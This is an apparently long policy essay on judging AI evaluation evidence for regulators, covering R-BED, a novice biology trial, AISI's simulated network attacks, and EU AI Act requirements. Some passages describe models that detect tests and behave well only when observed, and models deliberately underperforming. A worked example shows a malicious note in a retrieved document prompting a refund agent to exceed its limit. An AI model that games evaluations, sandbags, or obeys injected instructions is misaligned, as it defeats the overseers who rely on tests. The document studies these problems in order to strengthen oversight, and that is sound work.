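| The same, plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| With passages from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| With a report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
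| With as much retrieved text as fits | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

The condition explained 43% of the variation in accuracy, 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and 38% of the variation in dangerous overconfidence. The model's family, such as Llama or Qwen, explained only 9%, 8% and 17%.

This result depends heavily on two of the conditions. Clinicians wrote the explanations knowing the correct answers, and Wind and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what good evidence could achieve, not something a hospital could deploy. In the other four conditions, average accuracy ranged only from 73.5% to 78.1%, whereas model families differed by about 18 points on the questions alone. With only these four conditions, model family might well have explained more of the variation than condition did. Much of the remaining variation was between models of the same family, which often differed greatly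 in size.

The comparison between the two kinds of search is more useful to a regulator because a hospital could deploy either. Following the template, the claim would be that for these 34 models and 200 written questions, moving from a single search to a multi-step one raised average accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1% and dangerous overconfidence from 5.7% to 8.0%. A hospital that switched to the multi-step search for its accuracy could therefore make dangerous errors more likely, even with the same model. Applying the claim to scans, free-text reports or other specialties would require more evidence.

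### Old models and claims about "AI"

The model version is often the first detail left out of a claim. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that tested language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models as a class instead of about the models tested.

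Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far the tested models were behind the best ones available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. But only 18.4% of the papers with accessible full text included the test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to assume a date 180 days before publication. Among 746 papers that included the date and covered a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also use newer models, so this smaller gap may not apply to the other papers.

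A language model did most of the coding for the audit, but two people coded a sample that the authors used to correct the estimate for abstracts. The audit doesn't show that any paper's result would change with a newer model, as its authors acknowledge.

Limiting a claim to the models tested matters most to a regulator when a paper reports that AI can't do something dangerous. A newer model may have gained the ability, so a regulator who relies on the paper could wrongly clear that model. If an old model could already do the dangerous task, newer ones probably can too, though their safeguards may be better. The model's settings also matter, but among papers with full text that tested models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether it was on.

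### Joining results into a chain

A result is projectible to some unobserved cases if there are good grounds for extending it to them. Regulators seldom have one study that covers everything between a benchmark and real use, so they have to combine several. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) argues that this is not always justified, because two inferences can each be well supported even when the chain they form is not.

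To check a chain of inferences, Reynolds describes the start and end of each one by five fields: the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The end of one inference must match the start of the next in all five fields, or someone must supply evidence that connects them.

One of Reynolds's examples combines two hypothetical studies of legal work. In the first, a model correctly answers 90% of questions that come with all the necessary materials. In the second, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in memos drafted by an application that searches for cases itself. A law firm couldn't conclude from these results that its reviewed memos will nearly always be sound, because the first study didn't test searching and the second counted only fabricated citations. If the application misses a controlling case in 20% of its searches and the lawyers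 don't search again, a fifth of the memos will be defective even though both studies are correct.

Vendors similarly advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because they drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a pre-registered evaluation by Magesh and colleagues (2025), which found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters.

A chain can fail even if all five fields match. Suppose two systems each draft 1,000 memos for the same requests. The system with the higher benchmark score produces 100 defective drafts and the other produces 300. Lawyers catch 360 of the 400 defects, or 90%, so the firm expects final defect rates of 1% and 3%. But the better system's defects are mostly missing cases, which are hard to notice, and the other's are mostly fabricated citations. If the lawyers catch 60 of the first system's defects and all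 300 of the second's, the final rates are 4% and 0%. The correct calculation for each system is:

P(final defect) = P(draft defect) × P(lawyers miss it | draft defect from that system)

The firm went wrong by using the average for both systems in the last term. A developer could make the same mistake by combining a model's low rate of harmful answers with the 99% of harmful answers that a safety filter caught in a test. If the model's harmful answers are subtler than those in the test, more than 1% of them will reach users.

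Reynolds's audit would not automatically reveal such a problem. Comparing the five fields can expose studies that don't match, but discovering that the lawyers miss one system's errors more often requires knowledge of the subject. Reynolds also accepts that existing theories of validity can already accommodate these assumptions, and presents the audit as a way to make people state them.

### When a model recognises the test

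Every test differs from real use, if only because it is a test. If a model detects this and changes its behaviour, as evaluators warned in 2025 and 2026, a result that shows no problems may describe only how the model behaves when it believes it is being observed.

Suppose a model recognises a fraction t of the test prompts and always behaves well on those. The rate of harm in the test is then 1 − t times the rate when the model does not suspect a test, so the upper bound on the latter rate is the ordinary bound divided by 1 − t. If the model recognises 90% of 520 prompts, the bound rises from 0.57% to 5.7%. If it recognises all of them, the test gives no bound. The calculation assumes that the recognised prompts are otherwise like the rest, but the most blatantly dangerous prompts may also be the easiest to recognise.

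Running different tests may not help. Kaur considers a model that infers it is being evaluated and follows a single strategy throughout. All its results depend on that strategy, so ten clean benchmarks could provide little more evidence than one. A model that recognizes a test might also cause false alarms, if it does something in an obviously artificial scenario that it would not do in a real one.

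Evaluators can build test prompts from records of real use, or watch how the model behaves in a limited release. They can also report how often the model mentioned being tested, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If they have no evidence about whether the model behaves the same outside tests, the claim should cover only behaviour under test conditions.

### Is a narrow claim any use for a general-purpose model?

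A regulator's need for a broad claim does not make the evidence for it any stronger. Companies sell general-purpose models for uses nobody has listed in advance, so a developer could reasonably object that a claim about 300 tasks, one harness and three weeks is too narrow to help a regulator. The developer can state what it has not tested, sample more widely or restrict the model to what it has tested.

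Stating what an evaluation didn't test takes almost no effort. A report might say that nobody tested the model in languages other than English or with an attacker's own tools. This helps the regulator decide what to ask for next, but it doesn't make the model safer, and a long list of exclusions could become boilerplate that nobody reads. The most useful statement would name the untested condition most likely to overturn the result.

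Sampling more widely provides evidence, but the number of trials needed multiplies. Three harnesses, four kinds of user, five languages and ten kinds of task make 600 combinations. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% or more in each, with 95% confidence, would take 299 trials with no harm per combination, or 179,400 in total. Testers can skip combinations if they have good grounds to think a difference doesn't matter, but those grounds are a linking assumption and need their own support.

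Developers can make a wide sample more useful by reporting results for each kind of request. Suppose a model fails 1% of routine requests and 9% of unusual ones. If the test is 90% routine, the overall failure rate is 1.8%. A hospital where half the requests are unusual should expect 5%, which it can calculate only from the separate rates. Averages can hide other changes too. In an experiment Reynolds describes, researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. The typical average score moved by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven.

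Restricting the model's use brings the deployment closer to the evidence. Reynolds imagines an Ontario law firm that wants an AI application to draft memos on two kinds of employment question. The firm ignores the model's general legal score. It freezes the application, runs it on 200 past requests of each kind, and has lawyers review every memo. It will use the application for a kind of request only if the upper bound on the rate of defective final memos is below 3% and every citation in the final memos can be traced.

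| Kind of request | Defective memos after review | Bound on the defect rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a termination clause is enforceable | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Accept |
| The same, with irrelevant cases added to the search results | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| How much notice an employee is due | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Reject |

The firm can then use the application for termination clauses under ordinary search conditions, and test again if the model or database changes. Because the direct test replaces the benchmark and supports the narrow claim the firm needs for its decision, the firm does not have to decide whether the model has "general legal reasoning".

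The firm can do this because it controls who uses the application and for what. The developer of a public chatbot can withhold tools or limit access to certain customers, but it can't foresee every question. A developer that publishes a model's weights has almost no control over the model's use, because anyone can run and modify it.

Restriction is therefore usually the best choice where someone can enforce it. For a widely available model, a regulator should ask the developer to sample broadly from the most severe harms, using the strongest harness an attacker could plausibly use. The developer should also state plainly what remains untested. The regulator could also begin with a restricted release and allow new users or tools as the developer supplies evidence about them.

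## From an evidence tier to a deployment decision

Suppose a regulator gives a grade of "moderate" to the evidence that a new model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. Whether to allow the release depends on that grade, but also on how bad it would be if the claim were false, what other options the regulator has, and who bears the risk while the claim remains uncertain.

### What a decision needs besides a grade

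Moderate evidence might be enough for a model that a company offers through its own servers but far too little for one whose weights anyone can download, because the company can't withdraw weights once people have them. Instead of allowing or blocking a release, a regulator could also limit it to vetted customers or wait a month for a better test. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, blocking the new one prevents less harm.

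Someone also has to decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The public bears the uncertainty if a release can go ahead unless the regulator proves danger, whereas the developer bears it if they must first show that the model is safe enough. This decision is separate from rating the evidence, just as GRADE panels make their recommendations in a separate step from rating certainty.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how an inconclusive result can be mistaken for a reassuring one. Reflection, an AI developer, ran a small trial to test whether an early version of its Beam model helped novices more than Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. The novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus that could serve as a weapon. Comparing Beam with an available model makes sense when deciding whether its release would add to the risk. But Reflection reasoned that,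 because the sample was small and included a significant outlier, it could conclude only that neither model gives novices material help. Those are reasons to leave the question open. Reflection acknowledges that the trial covered one pathogen and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

### R-BED's rules for turning evidence into a decision

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a way to connect evidence to decisions about an AI system as installed, with its prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards. R-BED (Risk-Based Evaluability Design) is a preprint by one independent researcher, dated 5 November 2026, who states that nobody has validated it. Under R-BED, an organisation keeps separate records of the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the decision. Each important claim about the system gets one of four statuses:

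- **Supported (bounded):** The evidence is adequate for the stated population, versions, period and conditions. If the claim is about a rate, the testers must set the highest acceptable rate beforehand, and the upper confidence bound must not exceed it.
- **Refuted:** The evidence shows a violation of a required condition or control.
- **Unresolved:** The evidence is inadequate in some crucial way.
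- **Not applicable:** The organisation has documented why the claim doesn't apply.

A separate scale records who produced the evidence. I0 is the team that builds or operates the system, I1 is another team in the same reporting line, and I2 is an internal group with its own reporting line. I3 is an outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome. An outside firm that hopes for more work from the developer fits none of these levels, because it is neither internal nor commercially independent.

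The organisation then chooses one of five dispositions.

| Disposition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Deploy | Operate the system within stated limits |
| Restrict | Operate it only under tighter conditions while evidence is incomplete |
| Escalate | Refer the decision to a higher authority and don't expand use |
| Remediate | Fix a known problem and have it independently retested |
| Stop | Suspend or retire the system |

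Eight rules govern decisions to deploy or restrict:

1. The decision has a named authoriser, a date and an expiry date.
2. The record states what would invalidate the decision and how staff will notice.
3. Nobody deploys a system if the evidence refutes an important claim, or if an absolute prohibition is refuted or unresolved.
4. Nobody deploys it while a claim tied to a high-consequence harm is unresolved.
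5. A restriction states its scope, scale, duration and population. If a claim tied to a high-consequence harm is refuted or unresolved, the restriction must also rely on a tested control, outside the model, that prevents that harm.
6. A safeguard counts only if there is evidence that it works.
7. Where a harm would be high-consequence, the evidence can't all come from the team that built or runs the system, and the approver can't be the evaluator or the business owner. Security and privacy claims must cite specialist assessments.
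8. The record gives the remaining risk as an upper bound or as unknown, never as zero.

Under Rule 4, the developer or operator bears the uncertainty about serious harm. Rule 5 closes a loophole, since offering a dangerous system to only 5% of users exposes fewer people but doesn't make the system safer for those who use it.

Srivastava applies the rules to an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. In three of 20 tests, a malicious note in a retrieved document made the agent attempt a refund above its limit. Testers then forced 25 over-limit attempts, and none went through. The upper bound on the failure rate was 13.7%, above the 10% threshold set beforehand, so the claim that the system blocks such refunds was unresolved. The developers then added a check on the server, outside the model's control. An independent internal reviewer forced 60 more attempts, and again none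 succeeded. The bound fell to 6.0%, so the claim became supported.

Rule 3 still ruled out full deployment, because there was no evidence from realistic use that the agent would never complete an unauthorised refund, which was an absolute prohibition. The agent was therefore limited to 5% of customer requests for 30 days, with the tested controls as protection. No number of refunds without a violation can prove that one will never happen, so someone will still have to judge how many are enough.

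The type of statistical bound can also change the result. Srivastava explains the method with a one-sided bound, under which 29 clean trials are enough for a 10% limit. The refund example uses a two-sided interval, which requires 36. With 30 clean trials, the same claim would be supported under the one-sided bound but unresolved under the two-sided interval. Testers therefore need to register the type of bound as well as the limit.

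Srivastava warns that a record can satisfy all eight rules and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. Srivastava proposes seven hypotheses for future study, one of which is that the rules block decisions experts consider unsupported without blocking many they consider sound. It would be useful to test any scheme of this kind in the same way.

### When evidence expires

R-BED also has rules for when a developer changes an approved system. Each piece of evidence has a review date and a list of the system parts it relies on. When one of those parts changes, the response depends on how large the change is and how much the evidence relied on that part.

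| Dependence on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still applies. If a retest is due, nobody can use the evidence for new decisions, but an existing approval can continue until a stated deadline. If the evidence is invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved.

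Retesting only after major updates takes less work than repeating every test after every change, but a company could avoid a retest by calling a major update minor. Many small patches could also add up to a large change, and Srivastava lets organisations set their own limit on these. A regulator would probably need its own definition of a major change, or at least a few old test tasks that the developer must rerun after every update.

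### Four findings and four responses

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) offer a simpler scheme in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They focus mainly on claims that AI systems make about people, for example in hiring and healthcare.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning or measure | Reformulate or withdraw it |
| The claim is meaningful, but the evidence is insufficient | Get better evidence, narrow the use or don't rely on it |
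| The evidence supports a limited use | Permit only that use, with enforceable limits and monitoring |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend reliance, investigate and reconsider past decisions |

In the main example, an employer wants to reject applicants automatically if a model predicts that they will leave within a year. Managers interpret a low score as a lack of diligence, but people also leave because of poor conditions or better offers, so an assessor would make the employer withdraw that claim. The model predicted retention well among past employees, but the assessor would still block automatic rejection until there was evidence that the predictions work for all applicants, not only the kind the employer used to hire, and that rejecting people this way improves recruitment.

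Under R-BED, the claim about diligence and the claim about all applicants could both be unresolved. Mukundan and colleagues separate them because more data of the same kind can't support a claim if the data measure the wrong thing. The scheme also applies to earlier decisions, so if a regulator discovers that a faulty harness produced one model's clean result, it should recheck every other model it cleared with that harness.

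Mukundan and colleagues also suggest that when the evidence leaves several credible possibilities, the assessor should ask whether the same action would be justified under each. If so, the regulator can act without waiting for a more precise estimate. Their scheme is as untested as R-BED, and they say its effectiveness needs empirical study.

### The biology trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received goals but no instructions and had to work out which materials to use.

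The main outcome was completing three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together these resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The trial does well on pre-registration. The researchers registered it before participants started work, and registered a detailed analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. They disclosed several changes, including replacing the planned statistical test with one better suited to small counts. After the trial, they also cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure, because they had given participants too little DNA. They were still blinded then, so they couldn't have chosen the new threshold to favour either group.

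The sample provides less evidence than its size suggests, because only nine people achieved the main outcome. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. They calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with language models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

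The research organisation Active Site ran the trial, and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and two other organisations funded it. Staff at several AI companies helped design and run it. The funders had no authority over the design. The analysis code is public, so outsiders can check much of the work. Unless a regulator can identify an independent replication, it should grade this trial as a single study.

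The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a related study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. That study used computer tasks, and someone who designs an experiment well on a computer may still contaminate the cells in a laboratory. The study therefore neither replicates nor contradicts the laboratory result.

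| Claim | Support from the trial | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In this trial, language models did not detectably raise completion of the three tasks | Strong | Registered outcome and blinded scoring |
| Under these conditions, mid-2025 models did not multiply novices' success by more than about 2.6 | Moderate | Upper end of the confidence interval, from a single trial |
| The models helped novices grow cells | Weak to moderate | 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, which narrowly missed statistical significance |
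| The models gave novices no help | Unsupported | Participants with models got further on 21 of 22 steps |
| Models available in late 2026 give novices no material help | Unsupported | Nobody in the trial used them |
| A novice with a language model can't make a biological weapon | Unsupported | Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did separate, harmless tasks |

In a later analysis that they had not registered, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in the trial and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). This suggests a modest benefit, but there may be none.

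The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial doesn't measure how well a public product blocks dangerous requests. The trial also didn't bring out everything the models could do. About 40% of the participants with language models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of struggling cells might have helped a model give better advice. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

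A regulator can use the trial to challenge a claim that mid-2025 models had made novices several times more successful in the laboratory, but not to clear a 2026 model. Even for the models tested, the upper end of the interval would mean an increase in the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. A regulator who would object to an increase that large needs more evidence to rule it out.

### Claude Mythos Preview's simulated network attack

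AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a much smaller test with a more decisive result. The institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker can take it over in 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

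Three successes are more than enough to show that the model can complete this attack, provided the logs show that it carried out the steps and didn't exploit a fault in the simulation. AISI's post doesn't mention a registered plan, but one isn't needed to prove that a model can do something.

The same ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often the model succeeds, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. Estimating a rate near 30% to within five percentage points would take roughly 320 independent attempts. But an attacker can try more than once, and even if the true rate were only 7%, ten independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of at least one success.

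UK AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which completed the attack in six of ten attempts. This doubling is weak evidence of a better success rate, because a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time if the two versions were equally good. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also succeeded in three of ten attempts, so restricting Mythos Preview alone would leave at least one other model able to complete the attack.

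Real networks differ from the simulation in ways that larger samples can't correct. In the simulation, the model began with access to the network, there were no defenders, and it wasn't penalized for setting off security alerts. A 30% success rate there therefore doesn't mean that 30% of attacks on real companies would work. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it has access, but says it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

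A negative result from the same tests soon became outdated. In AISI's first tests, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial systems. AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show weakness at industrial attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems along the way. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. A regulator who had used the earlier failure to clear all versions of Mythos Preview, rather than just the one tested, would have been wrong, and there would have been no new product launch to prompt a review.

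### Should restriction need less evidence than release?

The AISI result gives no precise success rate and provides little evidence about defended networks, but a regulator could reasonably respond to it by limiting access to the model's hacking tools while finding out more. That limit might be justified whether the success rate is 7% or 65%, so the regulator wouldn't need to know the exact figure first.

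The losses from mistakes also support requiring less evidence before restricting a model. Suppose the regulator has three options with the following losses, where needlessly withholding a safe model counts as a loss of 1.

| Option | Cost if the model is safe | Cost if it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 50 |
| Release to vetted customers | 0.5 | 5 |
| No release | 1 | 0 |

With these invented costs, a full release is best if the chance of danger is below 1.1%. Release to vetted customers is best between 1.1% and 9.1%, and withholding the model is best above that. Evidence that leaves a 5% chance of danger is therefore too weak for a full release but good enough for a limited one. The range that favors limited release would shrink if vetted customers often leaked the model or if limiting access cost nearly as much as withholding the model.

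This argument supports a lower evidence tier for restrictions that are narrow, temporary and easy to reverse, but it doesn't justify acting on every hint of danger. In the biology trial, participants with language models made more progress, but the estimated benefit was modest and uncertain. Blocking all biology questions on that basis would certainly hinder students and researchers, for an unknown reduction in risk.

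The required evidence should instead rise with the cost of being wrong:

| Action | Reasonable minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Require more information or another test | A credible concern |
| Restrict a dangerous feature for a short time | A reproduced demonstration of the ability |
| Ban the model for a long time | Evidence of serious harm in realistic conditions, and that milder limits would not work |
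| Allow unrestricted release despite possible severe harm | Large registered tests with strong elicitation, independent replication and evidence that the results apply to real use |

Someone could reasonably dispute the third row. If the possible harm is catastrophic and irreversible, it may happen while the regulator waits for realistic evidence. The regulator might then have to rely on weaker evidence to continue a ban, but it should review the ban regularly.

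### False alarms, delay and lost benefits

A lower standard of evidence for restricting models will flag more safe ones. Suppose five of 100 new models are dangerous, and a low standard flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. On average, it flags 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so about two thirds of the flagged models are safe. If a stricter standard flags 60% of the dangerous models and 1% of the safe ones, it flags an average of three dangerous models and about one safe one.

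The lower standard catches 1.5 more dangerous models than the stricter one but also raises 8.55 more false alarms. It is worth using only if missing a dangerous model is at least 5.7 times as bad as needlessly restricting a safe one. That ratio would be easy to accept if the restriction were a two-week limit on hacking tools, but much harder if it were a year-long ban on a model that hospitals rely on.

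Restricting a model can also reduce safety, because defenders could use it to find and repair the weaknesses that attackers would exploit. AISI says that AI can bring large improvements in defence. If a regulator blocks the model for everyone while attackers use a similar one, defenders lose that benefit. Giving vetted security teams early access would preserve some of it, although small organisations with weak defences may not qualify.

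Developers might also respond by testing less carefully for danger. If one successful attack in a company's own tests can delay a release, its staff have an incentive to stop testing early. The regulator can reduce this incentive by making certain tests compulsory and treating a missing result as unresolved. Otherwise, an honest developer that found a problem would be worse off than one that never looked.

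Temporary restrictions may also become permanent because no official wants the blame for lifting them. In R-BED, permission to operate expires, so the passage of time always counts against the developer. Restrictions could expire too, with the regulator required to justify each extension with better evidence. The countdown should pause whenever evaluators lack the access they need, or a developer could get a restriction lifted by stalling.

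### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

The same disagreement arises when governments decide whether to regulate at all. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. The argument has merit because a badly designed law could impose large costs for years without making anyone safer.

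Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard can prevent governments from obtaining the evidence they need. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. And a dangerous system may work well until it suddenly fails. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it broke up on its tenth. On their own, nine successful flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

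Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks, hire outside assessors or report incidents. A lack of evidence may be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce reporting and testing requirements sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures.

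Casper and colleagues criticise the 2024 article for proposing vague milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, and for not listing the industry affiliations of five authors. In October 2024, its authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't refute the article's argument. As Casper and colleagues acknowledge, the article also calls for evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring, though without specifying what regulators should do.

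The two positions are therefore closer than their titles suggest. Both allow for a high standard of evidence before a government adopts costly, lasting limits, and both support more testing. They differ more on urgency and on how far to trust calls for further evidence. Neither makes clear how much evidence would justify a short hold on one model after a worrying test. Such a hold is substantive because it limits what the developer can do, but it need not be highly committal. Its cost and duration seem a better guide to the evidence required than its classification as substantive.

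Casper and colleagues may also underestimate the burden of process rules. They answer this objection by saying that the largest developers have already promised to do much of the work. A small company, however, might have to pay $300,000 or more for even the lightest of the outside audits that Brundage and colleagues propose. Another objection is that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is a good reason to have it.

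### Proportionate evaluation

A regulator still has to decide how much testing it can fairly demand. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, apply a principle of EU law to this question. Several of the article's authors work for the European Commission, though they write in a personal capacity. They set three conditions for requiring an evaluation:

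- **Suitable:** It provides enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, able to detect meaningful changes in performance, relevant to a specific harm and scientifically sound.
- **Necessary:** No less burdensome test would be as informative.
- **Balanced:** Its burden doesn't clearly outweigh the value of the information, given the model's risk and the developer's size.

They recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to harder ones if the results are worrying or unclear. Their example is a model that might find and exploit unknown flaws in software. In HonestCyberEval, testers show the model the code that contains the flaw. This makes the task unrealistically easy, so success is only a weak sign of danger. Failure is informative, though, because the model would probably do worse without the hint. If the model succeeds, the regulator could require BountyBench, which is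 closer to the work of security experts, or CyberGym, which covers more flaws but appears to be the most expensive.

This approach makes a null result more useful. If a model completes none of 30 tasks with hints, the 9.5% upper bound on its success rate should also hold for the same tasks without hints, as long as the testers use equally good tools and the model tries equally hard.

Running the cheapest test first also carries a risk, because a dangerous model that passes it never takes the others. Suppose 10% of dangerous models pass the first test and 5% of the rest pass the later tests. In total, 14.5% of dangerous models get through, and even perfect later tests could reduce this only to 10%. Testers should therefore use strong elicitation in the first test and give the harder tests to a random sample of the models that pass.

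Mougan and colleagues don't claim to have settled how to weigh what a test reveals against the burden it imposes. Researchers still need ways to compare tests on both, and the final choice involves a value judgement. The paper's principle concerns which tests a regulator may demand, so a developer could complete every proportionate test and still lack enough evidence for a full release. If better tests would be too burdensome, the regulator can limit the release to uses that the existing evidence supports.

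## What current laws and codes require of evaluation evidence

Several laws and codes now require developers of the most capable AI models to evaluate them, or to disclose how they do so. The EU's code of practice comes closest to setting a standard of evidence, because it calls for valid and reproducible tests and for outside evaluators. California's laws mainly regulate what developers disclose and which auditors the state will recognise. None of the texts in the table below includes a scale for grading how well evidence supports a claim.

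### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including by conducting and documenting adversarial tests. The article sets no sample size and doesn't require anyone to repeat a test.

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, in which the relevant part is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signing is voluntary. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, but Meta has not. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other adequate means, and it may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

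Before releasing a model, a signatory must evaluate it with "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts:

- **Internal validity:** The results are accurate within the test setting. A signatory might show this with large enough samples, measures of statistical power, or checks that test questions were not in the training data.
- **External validity:** The results are a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A signatory might document how the test differs from real use.
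- **Reproducibility:** Others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A signatory might point to a reproduction by a third party, or give the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, what it needs to rerun the test.

These parts overlap with the criteria for an evidence tier, but the listed ways of demonstrating them are only examples. A signatory could argue that its results are reproducible because it has handed over its code, even if nobody has run it. Rerunning the same tasks and code would also reproduce any flaws in them, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

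The code is more demanding about elicitation. Testers must be at least as skilled as the attackers in the signatory's own risk scenarios, and must give the model at least the tools that customers are expected to have. They must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately performs badly. A developer that tested a model's hacking ability with a bare terminal, then sold the model with a full set of software tools, would not comply.

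A signatory must normally also have qualified outside evaluators test the model. The evaluators need adequate access, information and time, and under the code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. They run their own tests and don't have to repeat the developer's. If a signatory searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator, it can proceed but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

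A signatory to the code can also skip the outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one, within a negligible margin of error, on light-weight benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and the old model has a 50% chance of answering each correctly and the new model 55%. If their results are independent, the new model will score no higher than the old one about a quarter of the time. The code requires signatories to allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", but doesn't specify how wide.

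### Who checks the evidence in the EU

A developer that signs the code must define measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, and apply a safety margin that allows for problems such as weak elicitation. It may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. As with R-BED, an unresolved question about serious harm should therefore hold up the release, but under the code the developer itself decides whether the question is resolved.

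The signatory explains its decision in a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on the market. Release doesn't wait for the office to approve it. The report must contain:

- all evaluation results needed to understand the risks, and how testers elicited and scored them;
- the reasons why the risk is acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
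- any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

Five samples are enough to show what a test looked like, but too few to check its score. If the scorer wrongly marked 1% of answers as harmless, a random sample of five would include such a mistake only about 5% of the time. An official would need to read 299 randomly chosen answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it probably should when the risk is serious.

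Signatories must update the report if its justification no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained new tools or caused a serious incident. For their most capable models, they must normally also update it every six months. This is a form of expiry date, although the developer does the reassessment.

Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act against these providers. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the provider's information is insufficient. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers that refuse can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

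Article 93 contains something like a threshold for evidence. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk when its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article attaches no such test to the harsher measure of restricting or withdrawing a model, which it allows where "necessary and appropriate", though the Commission would still have to act proportionately under EU law.

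The AI Office also needs enough specialists to do this work, because without them it would have to accept most Model Reports as written. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter recommended 100 staff for the office's AI safety unit.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

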